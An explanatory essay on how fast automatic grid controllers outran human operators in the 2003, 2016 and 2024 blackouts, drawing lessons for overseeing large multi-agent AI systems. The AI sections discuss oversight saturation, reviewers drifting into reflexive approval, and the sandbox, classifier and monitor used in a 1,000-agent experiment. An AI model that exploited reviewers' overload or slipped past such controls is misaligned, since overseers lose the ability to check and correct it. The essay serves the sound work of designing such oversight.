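# Automated agents that act faster than human operators can intervene: lessons from power grids for AI

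## Automatic controllers, human operators and AI agents: the basics

An electric power grid is a network of generators, lines and transformers that carries electricity from power stations to customers. People supervise it from control rooms, but automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. A controller is any device or program that reads a signal and acts on it without human input. Many grid controllers act within milliseconds, while a human operator needs minutes to notice a problem, understand it and respond. This usually works, but occasionally the controllers interact badly and disconnections spread faster than anyone can follow. This happened on 14 August 2003, in a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

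Power engineers have spent decades investigating such events and debating how to prevent them. People building large groups of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) now face a similar problem, with far less experience to draw on. How much they can learn from power engineers depends on some details of how a grid works.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Electricity moves at close to the speed of light and is still expensive to store in bulk, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Batteries are easing this constraint but have not removed it.

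Electric current divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with less impedance, which is the opposition a path offers to alternating current. Operators can't steer it by opening and closing valves, as they would with water. So when one line disconnects, its share of the power moves at once onto the neighbouring lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it. If they overload and disconnect too, the result is a cascade, in which each disconnection makes the next one more likely.

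The eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada form a single "interconnection", in which all the conventional generators turn in step. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a large generator failing in Kentucky. The resulting dip in frequency is measurable from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the area raise their output to make up the loss.

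### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Frequency is the number of full cycles that alternating current completes each second. It is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, and it depends on how fast the generators turn. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When there is a surplus, they speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency is usually compared to the water level in a tank, with generation flowing in and demand flowing out.

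Power grids tolerate only small deviations in frequency. Large ones make turbines vibrate, which can damage their blades. For a 50 Hz network, powerquality.blog's *Frequency Control in a Power System* (2023) treats deviations of up to 0.1 Hz as normal and the wider range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz as an emergency, though countries set their own values. The bottom of that range is only five per cent below the 50 Hz target.

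Heavy spinning machines resist changes of speed, and this inertia gives other controls a moment to work. Each conventional generator also has a governor, a controller that measures shaft speed and admits more or less steam to correct it. According to FERC, governors respond in a fraction of a second, before operators can act. EE Power's *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives 15 to 30 seconds for this first stage, called primary control. The two figures are compatible if FERC's is for the start of the response and EE Power's is for its full effect. Secondary control, also automatic, then brings the frequency back to its target over about 200 seconds. Only the third stage, with a response time of around 15 minutes, works "upon request".

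Wind, solar and battery plants mostly connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Their response to a disturbance depends heavily on their control settings, and FERC warns that a single fault can disconnect many of these plants at once.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current along a line. Generators typically produce power at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise that to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for bulk transport, then lower it in steps to the 120 and 240 volts of a North American home. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the lines. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts losses to a quarter because they grow with the square of the current.

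Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in an interconnection, but voltage can be normal in one city and dangerously low in the next. Voltage can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too far, and if it rises too far, current can jump through the air or break through insulation.

Reactive power supplies the electric and magnetic fields that motors, transformers and lines need to work. It doesn't itself turn wheels or heat rooms. FERC compares it to the effort of one of three people moving a large ball across a slope. Two push the ball forward, and the third keeps it from rolling downhill. The third person doesn't move the ball toward its destination, but the other two couldn't get it there alone. Because that person is holding the ball, they can't also push it forward. Similarly, equipment that carries reactive power has less capacity left for power that does work.

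A shortage of reactive power lowers voltage and an excess raises it. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, especially on heavily loaded lines, so generators or other equipment nearby have to supply it. Lines also consume reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage can fall too low on a hot afternoon of peak demand and rise too high on a mild day with little demand. High voltage contributed to the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

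### Relays and circuit breakers

Lightning, a tree or an animal can give current a path it should not have. Engineers call this short circuit a fault. The current rises far above normal and will wreck equipment if it continues.

A protective relay is a controller that measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a circuit breaker to open when the value passes a limit. The circuit breaker is the switch that physically disconnects the line or machine. An automatic disconnection of this kind is called a trip. Batteries keep this equipment working when the line is dead, and communication channels let a relay at one end of a line use measurements from the other end.

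Many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches a line, burns and falls away. Relays therefore often switch the line back on after a preset delay, which is called automatic reclosing. If the fault is still there, the relay trips the line again, and the line stays off until a crew repairs it. If the first relay or its breaker fails, a backup relay disconnects a larger section after a set time. Engineers design these systems to disconnect the smallest part of the grid that will clear the fault.

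An ordinary line relay works from measurements on its own line, which don't show whether the neighbouring lines can take the extra load when the relay disconnects that line. The relay can therefore work as designed and still leave the grid worse off.

Some problems develop much more slowly. An overloaded line takes time to heat up, stretch and sag towards whatever is below it. Owners therefore give their lines emergency ratings, some of which allow heavier loading for two or four hours. Operators can have hours to act or no time at all on the same line, depending on what has gone wrong with it.

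### Layers of control, sorted by speed

| Layer | Typical time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays and circuit breakers | Milliseconds | Disconnect a faulty line or machine |
| Automatic emergency schemes | Under a second to seconds | Act for the wider system, for example by cutting off some customers when frequency falls too low |
| Operators | Minutes | Change generator output, reroute power, order disconnections, call neighbouring control rooms |
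| Planners | Days to years | Study possible failures, set limits, decide what to build |

Grid engineers often measure time in cycles, each lasting about 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz. A relay and breaker on a high-voltage line typically clear a fault within a few cycles. The emergency schemes are for problems that disconnecting one piece of equipment does not fix. The best-known example is load shedding, which cuts off power to some customers to save the rest of the system.

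Operators mostly prepare for failures before they happen. Their main rule, the N-1 criterion, is that the grid must always be able to lose its most important single generator or line without pushing the remaining equipment past its emergency limits. When something fails, the automatic layers respond in the first seconds. The operators then have at most 30 minutes to work out which failure would now be the worst and adjust the system so it could survive that failure.

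Those 30 minutes give human operators time to act, on the assumption that the next serious failure will not come sooner. This assumption usually holds for unrelated failures. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that several failures in one area are probably connected. The first may have caused the second, in which case operators may have less than 30 minutes before the next one.

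Planners work on the longest horizon, from the next day to many years ahead, but their decisions govern the fastest events. When a relay trips a line in a twentieth of a second, it applies a numerical limit that an engineer chose, using their judgement, months or years before.

### AI agents and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as what separates an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, for example by sending messages or editing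 the same files. The agents may belong to one owner or several.

Such systems can already be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) with no internet access. An automatic filter (a classifier) checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

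### Outrun by speed and outrun by volume

People can lose control of a fast system in two ways, and the remedies differ.

Human operators cannot intervene in time when noticing an event, deciding what to do and acting take longer than the period in which an action could still help. A short circuit is a clear example, and adding more operators does not solve the problem.

Human operators can't keep up when each action is slow enough to check but there are too many actions. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action a minute that should be checked, and each check takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would occupy 500 people without a break. With only 400 people, the queue would grow for as long as the agents kept working, unless the checks got shorter.

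The Fermat experiment belongs mostly to the second kind. A person has time to halt a 28.7-hour run, but not to read everything the agents write. An earlier version of the project, with dozens of agents, produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Reading one line a second without sleep, a person would need 150 days to get through it. The 1,000-agent run used roughly 2 billion output tokens (the word fragments that models write), about a third as many as the earlier version. If a token is three-quarters of a word, that is over 14,000 words a second, and keeping up would take about 3,500 people reading at an ordinary pace.

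People could trust the proof without reading it because Lean, the proof language, checks every step mechanically. Few tasks have such a checker. Verifying legal work, as Reid and colleagues note, requires a qualified practitioner, so the volume problem applies fully there.

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and at greater scale than reviewers can scrutinise. The term covers both speed and volume, but it helps to separate them when designing safeguards. Several of the controls they propose are sensible ways to handle volume: capping each reviewer's load, pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows, adding reviewers, and letting fixed rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. But even a single agent can take an action that does its damage within a second of starting, and extra reviewers and shorter queues don't prevent that. The safeguard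 against such an action has to be in place before the agent starts.

The two failures also differ in how easily people notice them. When events move too fast for operators to intervene, the operators generally find out, because the power goes out. When reviewers have too many actions to check, the failure can go unnoticed. They keep approving, but they come to trust the automated output and tire of repeated requests, until they approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before any particular error gets through. A log that shows human approval for every action is therefore weak evidence that anybody was checking.

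Both problems can occur in the same event. In a cascade, equipment trips too quickly for anyone to prevent the next trip, and operators receive more messages about it than they can read.

### What has to be settled beforehand

If nobody can approve each action, what must be decided beforehand, by whom, and how is it checked?

On the North American grid, institutions settle the second and third parts of that question. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops reliability standards, and FERC approves them for the United States. Reliability coordinators, which have authority over wide areas, must follow the standards, as must the companies below them that balance supply, run the lines and operate the generators. Compliance was voluntary until a 2005 law made it mandatory, which had been the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's most important recommendation.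 FERC says it has approved more than 100 mandatory standards since then, but that neither the law nor the regulator can guarantee an end to blackouts.

In the Fermat experiment, one company made all the choices. It selected the tools, closed off the internet and put the classifier in front of every command. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, where one organisation has authority over every agent in the system. They distinguish it from shared platforms, where several organisations accept common rules, and from the open internet, where agents meet with no central authority. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can set limits for every agent, since a company can limit its own agents but not the strangers' agents they deal with.

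## How long people have before a cascade outruns them

Whether people can leave a decision until trouble starts depends on how much time they will have then. The response window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an action could still work. People can help only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + execution < response window

How late operators can act depends on the remedy. Operators with remote switches can cut off customers in seconds, while rearranging power sales between companies takes half an hour or more. Remedies also get weaker as the grid loses lines, because operators then have to cut off more customers to get the same relief, and a remedy that would have been ample may be useless an hour later.

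The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a good event to try the calculation on, because control rooms recorded their phone calls and equipment across the grid logged its operations. Operators could have acted during about the first hour, but not during the seven minutes that followed.

### The slow phase: 14:14 to 16:05

FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron, in northern Ohio. Its operators relied on software to alert them when a line tripped or a voltage went out of range. Shortly after 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, that software stalled while processing an event and produced no further alarms. The system was not set up to report that the alarms had stopped.

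At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. The software, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators that alarms were coming in again.

The rest of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, so if the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concludes that they could then have found the first lost line shortly after 15:05. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had happened.

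FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. MISO had software that estimated the condition of the grid every five minutes and tested what would happen if another line failed. Around midday an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a data problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the software could not reach a solution because its model still showed a tripped line in southern Ohio as in service. The software was not fully working again until 16:04.

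Meanwhile, the lines were failing. The table lists some of the main 345-kilovolt (kV) lines that failed in each phase of the blackout. Many smaller lines tripped between these failures.

| Time | Line | Time since the line above | Reason for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | – | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 26 min 22 s | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 9 min 32 s | Contact with a tree |
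| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | 24 min 22 s | Zone 3 relay, no fault |
| 16:08:59 | Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum | 3 min 2 s | Ground fault and zone 3 relay |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central | 7 s | Zone 3 relay |
| 16:10:36.2 | Argenta-Battle Creek | 90 s | Zone 2 relay set to act like a zone 3 |
| 16:10:38.6 | Erie West-Ashtabula-Perry | 2.4 s | Zone 3 relay |

All three lines that hit trees were within their emergency ratings, and Harding-Chamberlin was at only 44 per cent of its rating. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space it should have kept clear beneath the wires.

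After the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, and the operators had 30 minutes to restore compliance. The Hanna-Juniper line failed after 26 minutes, so even fully informed operators who used all 30 would have been too late to prepare for it. NERC classes the line failures as common-mode, with a single cause, unchecked tree growth, whereas the 30-minute rule assumes that failures are unrelated.

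People outside the control room kept calling about signs of trouble. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), asked about Star-South Canton, a line the two companies shared, which had tripped and reclosed five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it, so they did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. From 15:35 the calls came from power plants, and one FirstEnergy operator thought it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 another told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

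At about 15:45 FirstEnergy accepted that the Star-South Canton line was out of service, and a shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Three minutes later an operator sent staff to a substation. NERC considers this the first clear sign that anyone at FirstEnergy had begun to recognise an emergency. The dispatch came 43 minutes after the first line was lost and 18 minutes before the cascade.

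AEP's operators had understood more, and sooner, but they chose a remedy that was too slow. At 15:35 they asked PJM, their reliability coordinator, to arrange "transmission loading relief", which means cutting scheduled power sales to take load off a line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, which alone was longer than the time available. They are also usually for 25 to 50 megawatts (MW), and AEP wanted 350, so operators at AEP and PJM spent time checking why. Star-South Canton tripped while they were talking. The Task Force later calculated that the cut would have done little anyway, since most of the power on the line was going to customers in the region rather than to distant buyers.

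Diagnosis was no quicker when two organisations had to agree on it. At 15:55 PJM and MISO compared their readings for another line, Sammis-Star, found that they didn't match, and hung up without agreeing on any action. NERC remarks on the "eerie lack of urgency" in that call. A minute later PJM warned FirstEnergy that the line seemed to be above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. FirstEnergy was using a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the line, while PJM, MISO and AEP were using 1,076.

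### How much load, and by when

One remedy would probably have worked, which was to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force modelled this for two moments.

Cutting 500 MW of load before Star-South Canton's final trip at 15:41 would have lowered the line's loading from 91 to 87 per cent of its emergency rating, and cutting another 500 MW would have lowered it to 81 per cent. That might not have saved the line, which had already touched the tree below it twice. According to the modelling, however, it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star, which set off the cascade.

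By the time Sammis-Star was about to trip, the required cut had grown to 1,500 MW, about an eighth of the 12,080 MW that FirstEnergy was supplying that afternoon. The blackout eventually interrupted 61,800 MW. Alison Silverstein, an adviser to FERC's chairman, told reporters that with a cut of 1,500 MW "it would have been a local Ohio problem" (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*).

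The Task Force is inconsistent about the deadline for averting the blackout by cutting load. In its load-shedding study, it concludes that a 1,500 MW cut at any time before 16:05:57 could have worked. In its summary of the same events, it warns that by 15:46 it "may already have been too late" for a large cut to help. It seems safest to treat 16:05:57 as the latest conceivable deadline and not as one to plan around, because by the study's own figures the Sammis-Star line would still have been at 101 per cent of its rating after a 1,500 MW cut.

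This gives several response windows for the same remedy:

| Start of the window | End of the window | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41, when a working alarm would have reported the first lost line | 15:41:35, the deadline for a cut of 1,000 MW | 36 minutes |
| 15:05:41 | 16:05:57, the latest deadline for a cut of 1,500 MW | 60 minutes |
| About 15:45, when FirstEnergy saw that it was in trouble | 16:05:57 | 21 minutes |
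| About 15:45 | 15:46, the pessimistic deadline | 1 minute |

On the most generous count, detection took 39 of the 60 minutes. Whether the remaining 21 were enough depends on how fast FirstEnergy could have cut off 1,500 MW of load. The company had no automatic load shedding for this kind of emergency and few switches that let operators disconnect customers remotely. Its plan for cutting load was meant for energy shortages and involved calling out staff to switch groups of customers off and on in rotation.

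After a blackout in 1965, the north-eastern region required that operators be able to shed load by hand within ten minutes. FirstEnergy was outside that region and lacked this capability, so its 21 minutes were probably too short. Being able to shed load in ten minutes would have left 11 for diagnosis and decision, which is tight but possible.

Manual load shedding has worked when the operator already knew what to look for. On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly tripped the line beside it, and voltage around Boise began to collapse. The western grid stayed connected for 23 seconds before another trip split it into five pieces, and two million people lost power. The next day, under similar conditions and with the same early signs, an operator cut off load by hand as the voltage fell and contained the disturbance. The Task Force doesn't explain why the operator was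 able to do this in time, but the previous day's events had probably made the problem easy to recognize.

Other emergencies have left operators far less than an hour. The cascade that blacked out San Diego and neighbouring parts of Mexico in 2011 took 11 minutes from beginning to end (FERC and NERC, 2012). The region's reliability coordinator issued no directives in that time. FirstEnergy took more than three times as long to notice its first lost line.

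### How a relay can treat an overload as a fault

A relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line because of how relays of this type locate faults. The line had not touched a tree, and there was no short circuit on or near it when it tripped.

The most common relay on transmission lines is the impedance relay, also called a distance relay. It measures the voltage V and the current I at its end of the line and divides one by the other:

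Z = V / I

The result, Z, is the apparent impedance in ohms. During a short circuit, it indicates how far away the fault is. The voltage at the fault is close to zero, so the voltage at the relay is only what it takes to push the current through the wire between them. A longer wire has more impedance, so a higher Z means a more distant fault.

Engineers set the relay to trip when Z falls inside one of three zones:

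- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and has no delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, after a slight delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line, with a delay of one or two seconds. It is a backup for when the relay or breaker nearest to a fault fails.

However, an overloaded line or a stressed grid also lowers Z, the ratio of voltage to current, even without a short circuit. The overloaded line carries a high current, and the stressed grid has a low voltage.

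A rough calculation for the Sammis-Star line shows how far the apparent impedance fell. On a 345 kV line, the normal voltage between one wire and the ground is about 199,000 volts. At that voltage and FirstEnergy's emergency rating of 2,193 amperes, the apparent impedance would be about 91 ohms. Just before the trip, fault recorders measured 2,850 amperes, 130 per cent of the rating. If the voltage at the relay was 91 per cent of normal, roughly the value in the investigators' model for the Star end of the line, the apparent impedance had dropped to about 64 ohms, which a distant short circuit could also produce.

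The relay also uses the timing between voltage and current. The current rises and falls almost in step with the voltage when a line delivers ordinary power, but lags well behind when the line feeds a short circuit. Reactive power also makes the current lag, and the reactive flow on Sammis-Star was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. So both the size and the timing of the measured voltage and current had moved closer to those of a short circuit.

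Zone 3's delay doesn't help during an overload. It gives other relays time to clear a genuine fault, after which the current drops and the zone 3 relay resets. An overload can last for many minutes, so the timer runs out and the relay trips.

Several zone 2 relays in Michigan were set even more sensitively, reaching more than 200 per cent beyond their own lines with no intentional delay. After the blackout, the company that maintained them cut their reach from 88 ohms to 55. Timing aside, an apparent impedance of 64 ohms would trip a relay at the old setting but not at the new one.

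### The fast phase: 16:05:57 to 16:13

When the Sammis-Star line tripped, northern Ohio lost its last 345 kV path from the south-east. For the next three minutes, lines kept tripping, but after each loss the power settled onto the remaining lines. Then two more major lines tripped within seven seconds of each other, and large swings of power began to travel around Lake Erie.

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays set to behave like them. According to the Task Force, every one of these relays operated as it was set to. The last of the trips cut northern Ohio off from Pennsylvania. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw on the rest of the grid only through Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700 MW in less than a second. By 16:10:40, the flow had reversed, with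 2,100 MW going from Michigan into Ontario.

Zone 1 relays on two very long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped almost at once, because a surge of that size produces the same readings as a fault. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. It had been importing power, so it now had too little generation for its customers.

No operator could have diagnosed the events of the cascade as they happened. Thousands took place between 16:10:36 and 16:13, and even two thousand would be about 14 a second. By the end, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. To simulate the cascade, the investigators had to calculate 240 steps for every second. When they published their final report, almost eight months later, their simulation had reached 16:10:40.

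The only controls that could still help were automatic. Load shedding began as frequency fell, typically at 59.3 Hz.

| Area | Load that automatic schemes cut off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 10,648 MW | The western part stabilised with about half its load; New York City went dark |
| Ontario | 7,800 MW | Most of the province shut down at 16:11:58, including Toronto and Ottawa |
| New England | 1,098 MW | Most of the region kept its power |

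The area that shed the least load fared best because it had the smallest imbalance between supply and demand to correct. New England was producing slightly more power than it used when it separated, and it was not on the path of the largest flows. Eastern New York had been importing power. Within seconds, the automatic scheme disconnected more than 40 per cent of the load served by New York City's utility, but frequency kept falling because power plants were disconnecting too. Ontario was sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio until moments before its grid collapsed.

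Many generators had settings that nobody had coordinated with load shedding, so they disconnected just when the remaining customers needed them. Some tripped when voltage fell to 90 per cent of normal, or sooner. The Task Force points out that motors don't stall until voltage falls to about 70 per cent, and argues that if a plant needs an undervoltage relay at all, it should be set no higher than 80 per cent.

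In New England, operators could intervene effectively again once the swings had died down, when they had minutes to act and understood what was happening. Voltage began to fall as customers' equipment came back on, and by 16:40 operators had cut off 505 MW by hand to keep it from collapsing.

### If the relays had left the lines in service

The investigators estimated that if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not tripped the overloaded lines, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something and caused a real fault. Their main evidence was Dale-West Canton, a 138 kV line near Canton that carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

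During that time the grid would probably have stayed stable, readjusting after each loss. If this slow decline had lasted 15 minutes to an hour, they wrote, people might have recognised the problem and cut off load in Ohio.

The Task Force acknowledges that the estimate is loose. How fast a line sags depends on the wind, the line's loading and length, and its tension and clearance at every span between towers. The investigators thought the delay was impossible to predict, even with sophisticated modelling. They were much surer that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it and sped it up.

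The operators might also not have used the extra time well. FirstEnergy had known since about 15:45 that it was in serious trouble, but in the next 20 minutes it neither declared an emergency nor began to cut load. It might still not have acted with another 15 minutes. An extra hour would more likely have helped, because MISO's software was working again by 16:04, so at least one control room would have had a correct picture of the grid, and crews would have had time to reach the substations.

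Extra time would have helped slower automatic schemes too. Some utilities, though not FirstEnergy, had equipment that cuts off customers when local voltage stays low for several seconds. According to the investigators' model, such a scheme in north-eastern Ohio might have operated by 16:09:06 and relieved the overloads that spread the cascade. This qualifies the Task Force's statement that nothing could have limited the damage after 16:05:57. NERC judged more cautiously that the cascade would have been "difficult or impossible to stop with installed protection and controls".

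The relay settings partly determined how long people had to respond. With only heat and gravity acting on the lines, people would have had something like 20 minutes per line, but the relays reduced that to a second or two. No relay malfunctioned, and the engineers had chosen the settings with faults in mind, so testing whether the equipment worked would not have revealed the lost time. Anyone estimating a response window therefore has to account for the automatic actions that will occur during it, including the correct ones.

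The 1965 blackout began when a backup relay opened one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto because the line's load had passed the relay's setting of 375 MW. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds. The operators did not know the setting, so they could not have known how little time they would have if the load kept rising.

### The case for fast relays

Relays are fast for good reasons. Too much current can melt a line, and an arc between a line and a tree can start a fire. A generator that disconnects before it is damaged can help restore power afterwards. Without Zone 3, a fault could go on burning if the nearest breaker jammed. The investigators' alternative also has risks, because it gains time by letting overloaded lines heat up and sag until they touch something.

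These are strong reasons to disconnect a fault quickly, but much weaker reasons to disconnect an overload in one or two seconds, because heat takes minutes to build up. Sammis-Star was overloaded from 15:42 and carried the excess for 24 minutes before its relay acted. NERC adds that the rating it exceeded was for substation equipment, so the wire itself was not about to sag into anything. Engineers can keep such a line in service without slowing every relay down. They can shorten a relay's reach so that it still trips at once for a nearby fault but ignores a heavy load. Many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above, and NERC later set rules for how much load relays must tolerate.

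Keeping an overloaded line in service is still risky, because something will eventually burn or sag if nobody relieves the overload. The extra minutes are worth that risk only if someone is ready to use them, and on 14 August FirstEnergy was not. A company that sets its relays to trip early also protects its own equipment by shifting the overload onto other lines, which may belong to its neighbours. The Task Force recognised this conflict when it discussed power plants, where it wanted settings tight enough to protect the machine but wide enough to keep it connected for as long as possible. An owner who considers only the machine has little reason to choose the wider setting.

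## Finding harmful interactions between controllers in advance

The relay that started the 1965 blackout was in working order. When it disconnected its line, the load shifted onto four other lines. To foresee the blackout, someone had to compare the relay's 375 MW setting with the load on its line, but the operators who knew the load did not know the setting.

Most harmful interactions are harder to spot than that one. They involve several controllers, often with different owners, that respond to the same voltage or frequency and change it by responding. Some controllers also count earlier disturbances, so an event that has no lasting effect the first time can have a large one the third time. Such counters have cut off large amounts of generation in Australia and demand in Virginia.

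### Wind farms that counted voltage dips

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it until a breaker clears the fault, usually within a tenth of a second. Grid operators want generators to stay connected during the dip (engineers call this ride-through), because a generator that disconnects causes a shortage of power that continues after the fault is cleared.

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes damaged transmission lines in South Australia, and the faults caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. The state's wind turbines kept running through the first of them, but their control software counted the dips and cut a turbine's output once the count reached a preset limit. The Australian Energy Market Operator later found that nine wind farms had reached their limits and cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. More power then flowed in from the neighbouring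 state of Victoria to make up the loss, and the link carrying it overloaded and tripped less than a second later. All of South Australia, about 850,000 customers, lost power.

Manufacturers set such limits because every dip puts stress on a turbine, but the market operator had not known about them. Once it did, the wind farms quickly changed their settings. The turbines could have ridden through the same sequence of dips with the new settings.

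A test with a single dip would not have exposed the problem. Ride-through rules usually specify how deep a dip a machine must tolerate and for how long, and these turbines tolerated each dip until they reached the limit. *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026), from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, now lists the ability to ride through several disturbances in a row as a separate requirement from ordinary voltage ride-through.

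### Six dips in 82 seconds

Customers' equipment can count voltage dips too. Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over from the grid almost instantly when voltage drops. Most UPS units supply power from batteries until the voltage recovers or a backup generator starts.

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and left a permanent short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the line's automatic reclosing was set to make three staggered attempts at each end. Every attempt reconnected the line to the fault and caused another voltage dip. The relays and breakers cleared the fault properly each time, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, but the six dips together lasted about a third of a second.

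About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. No utility breaker had disconnected them. Their own equipment had moved them to backup power, and NERC found three patterns in how it did so:

- Battery systems carried the load during a dip and returned it to the grid soon after the voltage recovered.
- Rotary systems, which use a flywheel and a diesel engine, took the load and typically kept it until someone transferred it back by hand.
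- Some sites had a counter on top of the UPS. After a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moved the whole load to backup power and left it there until someone reconnected it by hand.

NERC engineers called the third pattern "3 strikes you're out" (Bauer, 2025, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*). It accounted for most of the loss, with about 1,260 MW leaving the grid at the third dip and staying off for hours.

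Each setting looks reasonable by itself. A second or third reclosing attempt often avoids the need to send out a crew. Counting dips is plausible too, because UPS batteries are meant for short interruptions and three dips in a minute suggest that more are coming. But the engineer who chose the reclosing sequence didn't know that customers' equipment was counting the resulting dips, and whoever set the counter's limit didn't know how many dips a single faulty line could produce.

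The grid withstood the sudden loss of demand. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and voltage reached 107 per cent of normal before operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC was more worried about the size of the loss, because planners had long prepared for a large power station to fail suddenly but not for so much demand to disappear at once.

### Why the counters acted at the third dip

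NERC published the time of each dip to the millisecond, so anyone can check the interaction by hand. A counter with a limit of N dips in a window of W seconds acts at the first dip, number k, for which

t(k) − t(k − N + 1) ≤ W

where t(k) is the time of dip k. With the typical rule, N is 3 and W is 60.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Dips in the past 60 seconds, including this one |
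|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lightning arrester fails | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose at once | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | End A recloses again | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | End B recloses again | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | End A, last attempt | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | End B, last attempt | 81.7 | 2 |

At the third dip, the formula gives 15.9 − 0 = 15.9 seconds, well inside the minute, so the counters act. The second pair of dips triggered the counters because it followed the first so closely. The last column also shows that the final pair did not matter. It came just over 60 seconds after the second pair, by which time a counter that had not yet acted would have been back to two.

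The utility could therefore have avoided the loss by waiting more than 60 seconds between the end of one pair and the start of the next. The dips would then have come at roughly 0, 0.5, 61, 66, 127 and 132 seconds, with no more than two in any minute.

The drawback is that the line would return to service later, because the second round of reclosing would begin after 61 seconds instead of 16. The delay would have done no harm on 10 July 2024, because the fault was permanent and no attempt could succeed. But some faults outlast the first instant attempt and clear a few seconds later, and the grid would then run without the line for an extra 45 seconds. That risk is usually small, since operators have 30 minutes to readjust after losing a line, but it grows when neighbouring lines are already close to tripping.

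Having only one end of the line test for the fault while the other waited would not have solved the problem. There would have been fewer dips overall, but still three in the first 15.9 seconds.

Data-centre owners could also have kept their load on the grid throughout by setting the limit at five dips in a minute, or at three in ten seconds. The burden would then fall on them, through more wear on their equipment and perhaps more risk to their computers.

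Spacing the attempts works only if the utility knows the counters' settings, including how they reset. Suppose the utility starts each pair 61 seconds after the start of the previous one, so that the dips come at 0, 0.5, 61, 66, 122 and 127 seconds. A counter that counts dips over the past minute never gets beyond two. But a counter also set to three dips and 60 seconds that clears only after a full minute without a dip would reach three at 122 seconds and disconnect the site, because the 56-second gap before that dip is too short to clear it. A counter set to three dips in two minutes would disconnect the site even earlier, at 61 seconds.

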